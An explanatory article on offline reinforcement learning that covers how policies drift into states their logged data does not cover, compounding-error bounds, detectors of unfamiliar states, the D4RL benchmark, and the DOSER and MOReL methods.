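# State-deviation correction in offline reinforcement learning: keeping a policy near the states its data covers

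## Why a policy trained on logged data drifts into states it has never seen

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in some environment, learns from rewards which actions to take, usually by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent must instead learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions, solely from a fixed log of past behaviour by people or other controllers. This approach suits settings where experiments are dangerous or expensive. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of medicine, where the log would hold the treatment histories of real patients and the actions would be their physicians' decisions.

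A policy trained on logged data can fail after deployment even if it chooses well in every state the log contains. Its own actions, or chance, may take it to a state the log does not cover. It will still choose an action there, because a neural network gives an output for any input, but no training example shaped that choice, and the next state may be even further from the log. This gap between the states a deployed policy visits and the states in its data is called state deviation, and it often grows over time.

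### The formal setting

Researchers describe the problem as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s'|s,a)$ for the probability of each next state $s'$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a simulated running robot, the state might be the positions and velocities of its joints, the action might be the forces on those joints, and the reward might be its forward progress.

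A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects, $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)$, so that with $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of the same reward now. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

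$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P,\;a'\sim\pi}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right]$$

Many algorithms learn $Q$ by repeatedly moving the left side of this equation towards the right side, and then shift the policy towards actions with high $Q$.

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a dataset $D$ of logged transitions, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced them. The dataset support is the set of states (or state-action pairs) with non-zero probability under the data distribution, in practice those close to logged ones. A learned policy that acts exactly as the behaviour policy did can do no better, so improving on it requires acting differently in at least some states.

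### Actions outside the data and states outside the data

An out-of-distribution (OOD) action is one the behaviour policy would not take in a state that is in the data. OOD actions cause harm during training. On the right side of the Bellman equation, $s'$ comes from the log but $a'$ comes from the policy being trained. If the behaviour policy never took $a'$ in $s'$, then $Q(s',a')$ is a neural network's extrapolation. Some extrapolations are too high, and the policy update favours actions with high estimated values, so it shifts the policy towards these errors. An online agent would try the overrated action and use the result to correct the estimate. Offline, the error remains and affects later estimates. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which soft actor-critic, a standard online algorithm, learned from a fixed log of a simulated runner. Its return rose and then fell sharply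 as training went on, and a larger log did not generally prevent the fall.

An OOD state is a state outside the dataset support that the policy meets in deployment. It does no harm during training, because every state at which training evaluates the Q-function or the policy comes from the log. The trouble starts when the policy runs. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, define the OOD state issue as the existence of a state $s$ for which

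$$d^{\pi}_{M_T}(s) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad d_D(s) = 0$$

Here $M_T$ is the environment in which the policy runs at test time, $d^{\pi}_{M_T}$ is the density of states that policy $\pi$ visits there, and $d_D$ is the density of states in the dataset. Taken literally, the condition holds for almost any policy with continuous states, since a robot practically never returns to exactly the same joint angles. Meeting the condition may also do little harm, because a network usually generalises well a short way from its training examples, so what matters in practice is how far the policy goes from the logged states.

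### How a policy leaves the data

Mao and colleagues list three causes. First, the policy may take OOD actions that training failed to suppress, and these lead to states the behaviour policy never reached. Second, randomness may lead to unseen states even when every action is familiar, because an episode can begin in a state missing from the log or an action can have a rare outcome the log doesn't contain. Third, something outside the system, such as wind or a person bumping into a robot, may push the agent off course, which no restriction on the policy's actions can prevent.

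Because starting states are random, a policy can begin an episode in a state that its data doesn't cover. In *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2022) use the example of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The simulator draws each of the 17 dimensions of its starting state at random between −0.1 and 0.1. The standard logs for this task hold up to a million transitions but only about 1,000 starting states. Splitting each dimension's range in half divides the region of possible starts into $2^{17}$, or 131,072, cells, and 1,000 logged starts can occupy fewer than 1% of them. Nearly every new episode therefore begins in a cell where no logged episode began. Whether this matters depends on how well the network interpolates over such small distances, and Zhang and colleagues expect the problem to be mild with large logs and serious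 with small ones.

### How small errors build up

Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one mistake is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. If the policy recovered immediately from every mistake, it would make one in 100 steps on average. But a mistake can lead it to states where it has less training data and is more likely to make another. In the extreme case where every action after the first mistake is also wrong, the expected number of mistakes rises from 1 to about 37.

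*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic statement of this effect. If a policy imitates an expert and errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on the states the expert visits, its total loss over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by up to $T^2\epsilon$. Some problems reach this bound, so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the extra loss. The paper's remedy, DAgger, runs the learned policy, collects the expert's actions for the states it reaches, and adds them to the training data. This can reduce the growth to linear in $T$, but it requires new interaction, which offline learning rules out.

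The same paper also shows that the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate on the states the policy itself visits and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can return to its normal course within a few steps, $u$ stays constant however long the task is; otherwise $u$ may grow with $T$, making the cost quadratic again.

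These bounds treat each action as either right or wrong, which suits a board game better than a robot, whose forces are never exactly right. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove a worse result for continuous actions in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. They construct systems that are exponentially stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away quickly on its own, and the experts are smooth and deterministic. Even in these systems, if a smooth, deterministic policy is learned from the expert's data, its error during execution can exceed its error on the data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The result depends on the form of the policy, not the learning algorithm, so it also covers offline reinforcement learning.

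More complex policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid the blow-up in stable systems, though not in general in unstable ones. Data that spreads widely enough around the expert's path limits the error even for plain imitation. The theorem describes a worst case in which the learner sees only expert behaviour, whereas many offline logs mix good and bad behaviour and so already contain some of that spread.

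*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that the effect matters in practice. Park and colleagues trained policies offline on six benchmark tasks, then continued training them online, and measured throughout how far each policy's actions were from those of a near-optimal expert. They measured this error on the training states, on held-out states from the same log, and on the states the policy itself visited. In many of the tasks, online training reduced only the error on the policy's own states, while the other two errors often stayed flat. The error on the policy's own states was also the best predictor of return. Park and colleagues conclude that current methods may already be about as good as they can get on covered states, and that very few explicitly control what happens on new ones. Distance from an expert's action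 is an imperfect measure, since two different actions can be equally good, but the pattern is hard to explain if poor learning within the data were the main problem.

### Conservative Q-learning, and why it does not teach recovery

Most offline methods answer the OOD action problem with pessimism, which means assigning low value to whatever the data does not support. Several of the state-correction methods build on one of these, conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. In its basic form CQL learns $Q$ by minimising

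$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[(Q - \mathcal{B}^\pi Q)^2\right]$$

where $\mathcal{B}^\pi Q$ stands for the right side of the Bellman equation as estimated from the log. The first term pushes down the values of actions the current policy favours, the second pushes up the values of logged actions, and the last keeps $Q$ consistent with the logged rewards and transitions. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pessimism. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a large enough $\alpha$ and with high probability, the value this gives the policy in any logged state is no higher than its true value. An OOD action then no longer looks attractive merely because nobody has tried it.

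That formula and the policy update that follows both average only over states in the log, so CQL doesn't train the policy on what to do in other states. Kumar and colleagues note that the policy may still suffer from state shift at test time. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a grid world in which most logged actions are "right", and the policy tends to go "up" when it meets a wall. An agent that starts just off the logged path and follows this pattern moves further and further from the data, although each action is typical of the log.

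Restricting actions does help indirectly, since a policy that acts much like the behaviour policy should visit much the same states. Levine and colleagues show that if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) is at most $\epsilon$ in each state, their state visitation distributions differ by an amount of order $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the multiplier is 10,000, so the guarantee is very loose. It also doesn't cover external disturbances.

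Mao and colleagues plotted the states that trained policies visited on one HalfCheetah log. CQL and TD3+BC, a method that adds an imitation term to the policy's objective, both tended to reach states outside the data from which even a good policy could earn very little. The plot covers only one dataset and comes from the developers of a rival method, but it is consistent with the formula. State correction trains the policy to choose actions that lead from OOD states back to states in the data. State deviation correction (SDC) does this by training on perturbed copies of logged states. Other methods discourage the policy from leaving the data, as MOReL does with a heavily penalised HALT state that exists only in training.

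### The D4RL benchmark

Most papers on these methods report results on D4RL (Fu et al., 2020), a collection of logs and simulators released so that researchers could compare offline methods on the same data. Researchers train a policy on a log, then run it in the simulator to measure its return. The most common tasks are three simulated running tasks (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d) and AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and is rewarded only when it reaches the goal.

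| Dataset | How Fu and colleagues produced it | Transitions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Ran a randomly initialised policy | 1 million |
| Medium | Trained a policy online, stopped early and ran it | 1 million |
| Medium-replay | Kept everything the policy experienced in training up to the medium level | about 100,000 to 200,000 |
| Medium-expert | Mixed equal parts of expert and medium data | 2 million |
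| AntMaze, play | Sent the robot between hand-picked places | 1 million |
| AntMaze, diverse | Sent the robot from random starts to random goals | 1 million |

These logs differ in which states they cover. A medium log records one mediocre policy, while a medium-replay log is much smaller but records the varied behaviour of a policy still learning. In AntMaze, a planner picks waypoints for the robot, which leaves the data with narrow coverage, according to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025). The task also requires stitching, which means joining pieces of separate logged journeys into a route that no logged journey followed from end to end.

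The D4RL score puts returns on a common scale:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

A random policy scores 0 and the reference expert scores 100, so a policy that beats the expert scores above 100. In AntMaze the reference returns are 0 and 1, so the score is the percentage of episodes in which the robot reaches the goal. For the runners, *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) gives the average scores of the logged behaviour in the widely used second version of the data as about 41 for HalfCheetah medium, 27 for HalfCheetah medium-replay and 62 for Walker2d medium. A new method that scores 41 on HalfCheetah medium has therefore only matched the average in its data.

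Scores from different dataset versions are not always comparable. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) note in *Minari* that D4RL is still the default benchmark although its original software has not been maintained, and they have regenerated its tasks on current simulators. Their separate set of runner logs uses stronger reference experts (1.34 times the D4RL return on HalfCheetah), so a score of 100 there requires a higher return. Park and colleagues describe the D4RL runner tasks as relatively simple and saturated, which leaves little room for a better method to stand out.

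D4RL has a more basic limit for studying state deviation because it measures return, not distance from the data. A policy can leave the data and still score well, or stay close to data from a random policy and score close to 0. Fu and colleagues also say that their tasks do not explore randomness in the environment in depth, and the standard evaluation includes no outside disturbances. A high D4RL score is therefore weak evidence that a policy can recover from a disturbance, and researchers who want to test that have to add the disturbances themselves.

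## How a method decides whether a state is familiar

Any method that keeps a policy near its data needs a way to tell how well the data covers a state. A familiarity measure is a score for this, such as a density, a distance or a disagreement between models. Many methods turn the score into a yes-or-no test by setting a threshold. For example, in *Lyapunov Density Models*, Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022) count a state-action pair $(s,a)$ as in-distribution if the data density $P(s,a)$ exceeds a chosen level $c$. They point out that a model trained on the data may still be inaccurate at pairs that pass this test.

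Researchers often grade a familiarity measure by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random unfamiliar input as less familiar than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. State correction also requires the measure to rank unfamiliar states against one another, which AUROC doesn't test. Without that ranking, the measure can't indicate which direction leads back to the data once the policy has left it.

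### Density models

The simplest density model, kernel density estimation, places a small bump on each of the $n$ logged states and averages them:

$$\hat p(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} K_h(s-s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is a logged state and $K_h$ is a bump of width $h$ that integrates to 1. The estimate gets worse in higher dimensions because almost every state is then far from every bump. The usual score is $-\log(\hat p(s)+\epsilon)$, where the small constant $\epsilon$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Far from the data, $\hat p$ is negligible next to $\epsilon$, so all distant states get nearly the same score, and the score gives a recovering policy no direction to follow.

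Neural networks scale better to many dimensions, and four kinds are common:

- A normalising flow is an invertible network $f$ that maps each input to a point $z=f(x)$ and is trained so that these points follow a standard Gaussian. It gives an exact density, $\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \partial f/\partial x\right|$.
- A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an input into a short code and reconstructs it. It gives only a lower bound on the density.
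- An energy-based model outputs an energy $E(x)$, and the density is $e^{-E(x)}/Z$. The constant $Z$ is too expensive to compute, but ranking inputs under one model doesn't require it.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from noisy copies of the data. A density can be computed from it, but some methods use its denoising error instead.

The missing $Z$ does matter for energies that depend on a state and action. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) learns an energy $E(s,a,s')$ that is low when $s'$ is a plausible next state. It cuts off an imagined trajectory when even the best next state it can find has an energy above a threshold. The training loss compares the true next state with false ones for the same $s$ and $a$, so adding any function of $s$ and $a$ to the energy leaves the loss unchanged.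 The loss therefore doesn't make energies comparable across state-action pairs, although using a single threshold assumes they are. The method raised returns on standard benchmarks, but it also penalises disagreement between value estimates, so the gain doesn't show that the threshold works.

### Density depends on units and coordinates

Density is probability per unit of volume, so the effect of a fixed density threshold depends on the units. If a robot's logged positions are spread evenly over 2 metres, their density is 0.5 per metre, or 0.005 per centimetre. A threshold of 0.1 accepts every logged position when the unit is metres and rejects every one when it is centimetres. Setting the threshold at a percentile of the logged states' densities avoids this, because a change of units multiplies all the densities by the same factor.

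A percentile doesn't help when the change of coordinates stretches some regions more than others. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the standard formula for an invertible change of coordinates $f$:

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

A change of coordinates can alter how states rank by density if its Jacobian determinant varies from place to place. Le Lan and Dinh construct coordinates in which every point has the same density, and others in which the ranking is reversed. Because their argument assumes a perfect density model, more data or a better network would not help. In practice, recording the logarithm of a robot's speed instead of the speed itself can change which states count as unusual.

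*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that likelihood, the density a model gives an input, is the optimal detector if unfamiliar inputs are uniformly distributed. This is compatible with density depending on the choice of coordinates, because whether a distribution is uniform depends on that choice too. Choosing coordinates for a density test therefore amounts to guessing where the unfamiliar states will be.

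In high dimensions, density can also be highest where samples almost never fall. In a 100-dimensional standard Gaussian, the density at distance $r$ from the origin is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$, so the origin is the densest point. But $r^2$ averages 100, and samples lie about 10 units out, where the density is $e^{-50}$ times that at the origin. Samples rarely fall near the origin because the region around it has so little volume, yet a density threshold would still treat it as the most familiar point. The effect is weaker in HalfCheetah's 17 dimensions, but a Gaussian there would still be about 5,000 times denser at its centre than at a typical sample.

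*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes accepting inputs whose log-density is close to the average for the data, rather than all inputs whose log-density is high. This test caught unfamiliar inputs in several cases where plain likelihood had failed. It also depends on the coordinates used to represent the inputs, as Le Lan and Dinh show. Whether accepting a state at the centre of the data does harm depends on the task. A network may interpolate well to a point with data on all sides, but the average of many running poses may be a pose that no running robot takes.

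### When unfamiliar inputs get high likelihood

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The flow gave the unfamiliar house numbers a higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 images, with averages of 2.39 and 3.46 bits per dimension, where lower means more likely. VAEs and PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, showed the same effect. A flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images the higher likelihood.

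*Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (2019) reported that simpler images tend to get higher likelihoods. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use a formula from earlier work that helps to explain why. For familiar data $P$, unfamiliar data $Q$ and a model $P_\theta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log P_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log P_\theta] = D_{KL}(Q\|P_\theta) - D_{KL}(P\|P_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

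$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $H$ is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. A good model makes $D_{KL}(P\|P_\theta)$ small. But if $Q$ is much less spread out than $P$, $H(Q)-H(P)$ can be negative enough to make the whole expression negative, and the unfamiliar data then get the higher average likelihood.

Kim and Yoon's remedy is to add noise to each input before scoring it, with more noise for inputs less similar to the stored training examples. This corrected the ranking on ten pairs of image datasets. A variant that discarded the image and scored only the noise did about as well, which suggests that the improvement comes mostly from the similarity to stored examples.

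*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains that models can give these inputs high likelihood yet never generate them because a region can have high density but almost no probability if its volume is tiny. Its example is a mixture of two Gaussians, one flat like a sheet and one thin like a thread. Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 samples come from the sheet, and that both shapes have a width of 1 in their wide directions and 0.0001 in their narrow ones. The density at the centre of the thread is then about ten times that at the centre of the sheet. Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept an input only if its likelihood is high and the model's density spreads in enough directions around it.

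Most of this evidence comes from images, which have thousands of strongly correlated dimensions, while a robot's state may have fewer than 20. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) tested a flow on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 columns. The flow's average AUROC was 0.86, the best of 14 methods. The paper's definition of the paradox is lenient because it requires the flow to do clearly worse than most rival detectors, which excludes datasets on which nearly every method fails. The paper attributes the difference from images to fewer dimensions and weaker correlations. The second reason may not apply to a running robot, because its joints move together. According to the formula, the states most likely to cause trouble are those much less varied than the data, such as those of a robot lying still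 after a fall.

### Distance to logged states

A method can measure how unfamiliar a state is by its distance to the nearest logged state, $\min_i \|s-s_i\|$. This distance requires no density model and keeps growing as the state moves away from the data. Searching a million transitions at every training step is slow, so *Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduces PRDC, which speeds up the search with a data structure called a KD-tree. For each logged state $s$, PRDC finds the logged state-action pair nearest to $(s,\pi(s))$ and uses it to keep the policy's action close to the data.

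DOGE, a method from *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function* (2022), replaces the search with a network that outputs a weighted combination of distances to all the training data. Combining distances can hide gaps. If half the logged actions in a state are at −1 and half at 1, the average distance to them is 1 everywhere from −1 to 1, even though no logged actions lie in between. PRDC and DOGE both constrain the policy's actions in logged states, but neither trains it to recover from other states.

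*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) shows how large a penalty must be to rule out overestimation at distance $d$ from the nearest logged state-action pair. It assumes that the learned Q-function can change by at most $\hat L$ per unit of distance, that the true optimal Q-function can change by at most $L^*$, and that the learned one is off by at most $\epsilon$ on logged pairs. The error at distance $d$ is then at most $(\hat L + L^*)d + \epsilon$, so a penalty at least that large rules out overestimation. The main weakness is that $L^*$ is not known in advance. Where a small difference decides whether a robot falls, the optimal value can change very steeply, so the penalty must be large.

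Every distance also depends on how the states are encoded. Joint angles of 1° and 359° are 358 apart as numbers but only 2° apart in reality, and encoding each angle by its sine and cosine fixes this. Combining positions in metres with velocities in metres per second requires a decision about how much of one equals how much of the other. The Mahalanobis distance makes that decision from the data:

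$$(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the data and $\Sigma$ its covariance. This removes the dependence on units, but it treats the data as a single ellipse. If the log contains two separate clusters, the most familiar point by this measure can lie in the gap between them.

### Disagreement within an ensemble, and prediction error

An ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same data from different starting weights or on different random samples of it. For $M$ dynamics models, each predicting a next state $\hat s'_m$, the disagreement is

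$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left\|\hat s'_m - \bar s'\right\|^2$$

where $\bar s'$ is the average prediction. Where data are plentiful, training pushes the networks towards the same answer. Elsewhere they often differ, and MOReL uses such disagreement to decide when to end an imagined episode in its HALT state.

The models in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction, because they share their data and often their architecture. Suppose a log records a robot moving about a room without ever touching a wall. Every model can learn that the next position is the current position plus velocity times elapsed time, and they will then all predict that the robot passes through the wall. Conversely, the models may disagree about a well-covered state if its outcomes are very random.

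Prediction-error methods score a state by the error of a single trained network. An autoencoder trained to compress and reconstruct the logged states should reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly, so its reconstruction error can serve as the score. However, the network may generalise well enough to reconstruct unfamiliar states too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a diffusion model trained on ImageNet photographs that often accurately reconstructed noisy images of textures it had never seen. A dynamics model's error, the difference between its predicted next state and the real one, avoids that problem but requires the real next state. It can therefore flag unfamiliar states after deployment but can't score hypothetical states during offline training.

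### How the measures compare on a working agent

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compared eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing task with an eight-dimensional state. They fitted each detector to 30 normal episodes of one trained policy, then introduced nine kinds of fault, with 20 episodes for each. They compared scores from faulty and normal episodes at the same time steps. Under this control, one detector's AUROC fell to 0.54, because it had looked good largely by telling late steps from early ones.

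| Detector | Mean AUROC over nine faults |
|---|---|
| Prediction error of an ensemble of dynamics models | 0.874 |
| Statistics of a moving window of recent steps | 0.839 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 0.705 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 |

No detector was best on every fault. Kernel density was best when an engine command became stuck, with an AUROC of 0.919. This fault is the closest to state deviation because it drives the craft into new states. When the sensors reported states from a few steps earlier, the best detector reached only 0.697, because each delayed state was itself familiar. The hardest fault to detect changed the craft's motion only when the main engine fired, and the best detector reached 0.636.

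The ranking comes from one simple environment and one policy, so it may not carry over to larger robots. According to Mittag and colleagues, other recent methods also score more than single states. DEXTER (2024) applies an anomaly detector to statistics of the observations over time, and a 2025 method scores whole transitions with a learned model.

### DOSER: sorting unfamiliar actions by where they lead

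A method that measures familiarity must still decide what to do with unfamiliar actions. Methods such as CQL penalise them all, including any that would have done better than the logged actions. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents DOSER, which penalises some unfamiliar actions and rewards others.

DOSER trains two diffusion models, one on the logged actions given their states and one on the logged states alone. To score an action $a$, it adds noise, removes the noise in a single step, and measures how far the result is from the original:

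$$\mathcal{E}_a(s,a) = \left\|a - \epsilon_{\theta_a}(a + \sigma\epsilon,\ \sigma,\ s)\right\|$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, $\sigma$ is its scale, and $\epsilon_{\theta_a}$ is the denoising network. States get a score $\mathcal{E}_s$ in the same way. The method treats an action or state as OOD if its score exceeds a chosen percentile of the scores in the logged data.

DOSER uses a learned dynamics model to predict the state an OOD action would lead to. It also draws ten actions from its model of the behaviour policy, takes the one with the highest Q-value, and predicts the next state for that action. The OOD action counts as beneficial if its predicted next state is familiar and has a value at least as high as that of the other predicted state. Otherwise it counts as detrimental, and training pushes its Q-value towards the lowest possible return. The target for a beneficial action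 includes a bonus equal to the difference between the two states' values.

DOSER averaged 93.2 across nine D4RL runner datasets, against 93.0 for A2PR, the best earlier method in the comparison, and 77.6 for CQL. Its clearest lead was on HalfCheetah medium-replay, where it scored 63.0 and A2PR scored 56.6. A version that penalised all out-of-distribution actions equally averaged about 91.6, so most of the performance comes from the detector and the uniform penalty, while the sorting and the bonus together add less than two points.

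Wang and colleagues also tested the detector directly by adding noise to 5,000 logged actions, with the threshold at the 99th percentile. It caught all of the altered actions at noise scale 5 and missed 168 at scale 1. At scale 0.5 it missed 2,090, or 42%, although its AUROC was 0.96. The measure separated altered from unaltered actions well, but the threshold was too lenient to catch many of the altered ones. Actions in the runner tasks range from −1 to 1, so the smallest noise is the most realistic test.

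The best threshold depends on the dataset. Wang and colleagues use the 99th percentile for most runner datasets but the 80th for some narrow ones, so a fifth of the logged actions in those datasets count as out-of-distribution. They compare thresholds by the return each achieves in the simulator, which isn't possible with only logged data.

In a toy task where an agent moves along a line, DOSER's score separated familiar from unfamiliar actions better than an ensemble of five dynamics models, which often classified unfamiliar actions as familiar. But if the next position is simply the current one plus the step, the five models may agree on an unfamiliar action because they all predict its result correctly. Disagreement among the models is a better measure of whether a prediction can be trusted than of whether the dataset contains similar actions.

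DOSER sorts unfamiliar actions using a dynamics model's predictions, which are least reliable for those actions. If the model wrongly predicts a state that resembles a logged one, DOSER could classify a dangerous action as beneficial. Wang and colleagues list dependence on the dynamics model as a limitation. The check also covers only one step, and every path from a familiar state may still lead out of the data. Lyapunov density models address this problem.

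## MOReL: a halt state that exists only in training

DOSER relies on a dynamics model's predictions even for unfamiliar actions. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) also trains a policy with a dynamics model, but any step that the model may get wrong leads to an artificial state called HALT instead of the predicted state. In HALT, the policy receives a negative reward forever, so it learns to avoid such steps. HALT exists only during training, not in the real environment.

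### From the log to a pessimistic model

MOReL starts by fitting a dynamics model $\hat P(s'|s,a)$ to the logged transitions. It then marks a state-action pair as known if the model's distribution over next states is guaranteed to be within a total variation distance $\alpha$ of the true one. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. All other pairs are marked unknown, even if the model happens to be accurate there. A pair can be known without appearing in the log, because the model may generalise to it. MOReL can therefore use some actions that the behaviour policy never took.

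The next step builds a pessimistic Markov decision process (P-MDP), an altered copy of the learned model:

| Situation | Reward at this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Known pair | $r(s,a)$ | Drawn from the learned model $\hat P$ |
| Unknown pair | $r(s,a)$ | HALT |
| Any action in HALT | $-\kappa$ | HALT |

The policy can never leave HALT, so entering it is worth $-\kappa/(1-\gamma)$.

Finally, MOReL searches for the best policy in the P-MDP, which can be done with any planning method. Kidambi and colleagues simulate many trajectories with the current policy and shift it towards the actions that led to higher returns. The algorithm outputs only the finished policy.

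MOReL takes its division of state-action pairs into known and unknown from older online learning algorithms such as R-MAX, which gives unknown pairs the highest possible reward so that the agent explores them. An offline agent can't learn anything by visiting unknown pairs, so MOReL penalizes them instead.

### The detector in practice

Nobody can measure the distance to a true distribution that they don't know, so the working version of MOReL uses disagreement within an ensemble of four networks. It measures this as the largest distance between any two of their predictions for a pair:

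$$\text{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j}\left\|f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a)\right\|$$

MOReL treats a pair as unknown if the networks' disagreement on it exceeds $\mu_d + \beta\sigma_d$, where $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the disagreement over the logged pairs. At $\beta = 0$ the threshold equals the average disagreement on the log, so many logged pairs count as unknown. The largest $\beta$ that Kidambi and colleagues allow sets the threshold to the highest disagreement in the log, so every logged pair counts as known. They tuned $\beta$ separately for each dataset. Because networks can agree on a wrong prediction, this test doesn't guarantee that the model is accurate on any particular pair.

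The working version also ends the imagined trajectory at the first unknown pair and applies one large penalty, instead of continuing in HALT forever. A single penalty of $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ has the same discounted value as receiving $-\kappa$ at every step forever, but the working version's penalty is a different size. The theory sets $\kappa$ to the largest possible reward, so in a task with rewards of up to 3 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, HALT would be worth −300. The penalty for the one-legged Hopper robot was 50 below the lowest logged reward.

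### What the theorem promises

Kidambi and colleagues prove a theorem that compares any policy's value in the P-MDP with its value in the real environment. Let $J(\pi,\mathcal M)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the real environment and $J(\pi,\hat{\mathcal M}_p)$ its expected return in the P-MDP. Let $\rho_0$ and $\hat\rho_0$ be the true and learned distributions of starting states, let $D_{TV}$ be total variation distance, and let all rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. Returns then lie between $-V_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$, where $V_{\max} = R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. A single quantity collects the effects of the model's errors:

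$$\Delta = 2V_{\max}\left(D_{TV}(\rho_0,\hat\rho_0) + \frac{\gamma\alpha}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

With $\kappa = R_{\max}$, the real value has a floor:

$$J(\pi,\mathcal M) \ge J(\pi,\hat{\mathcal M}_p) - \Delta$$

A policy that does well in the P-MDP will therefore do at least about as well in reality. It behaves the same way in both until it takes an unknown action, apart from the errors that $\alpha$ and the starting distribution allow for. After that, the P-MDP gives the lowest possible reward at every step, so the rewards in reality can't be lower.

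The theorem also limits how far the P-MDP can underrate a policy:

$$J(\pi,\hat{\mathcal M}_p) \ge J(\pi,\mathcal M) - \Delta - 2V_{\max}\,\mathbb E\left[\gamma^{T^\pi_{\mathcal U}}\right]$$

Here $T^\pi_{\mathcal U}$ is the hitting time, the number of steps before the policy first takes an unknown action in the real environment, or infinity if it never does. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $\gamma^T$ is 1 if the policy takes an unknown action immediately, 0.37 if it first does so at step 100, and 0 if it never does.

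The hitting time matters most for the optimal policy. Kidambi and colleagues show that, apart from small errors, MOReL's policy falls short of the optimal one by at most the last term, evaluated for the optimal policy. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the optimal policy first leaves the known region at step 300, MOReL loses at most about 10 points on a scale from −100 to 100. If the optimal policy leaves at step 10, the bound is 181 points, which is almost the full 200-point range and so guarantees very little.

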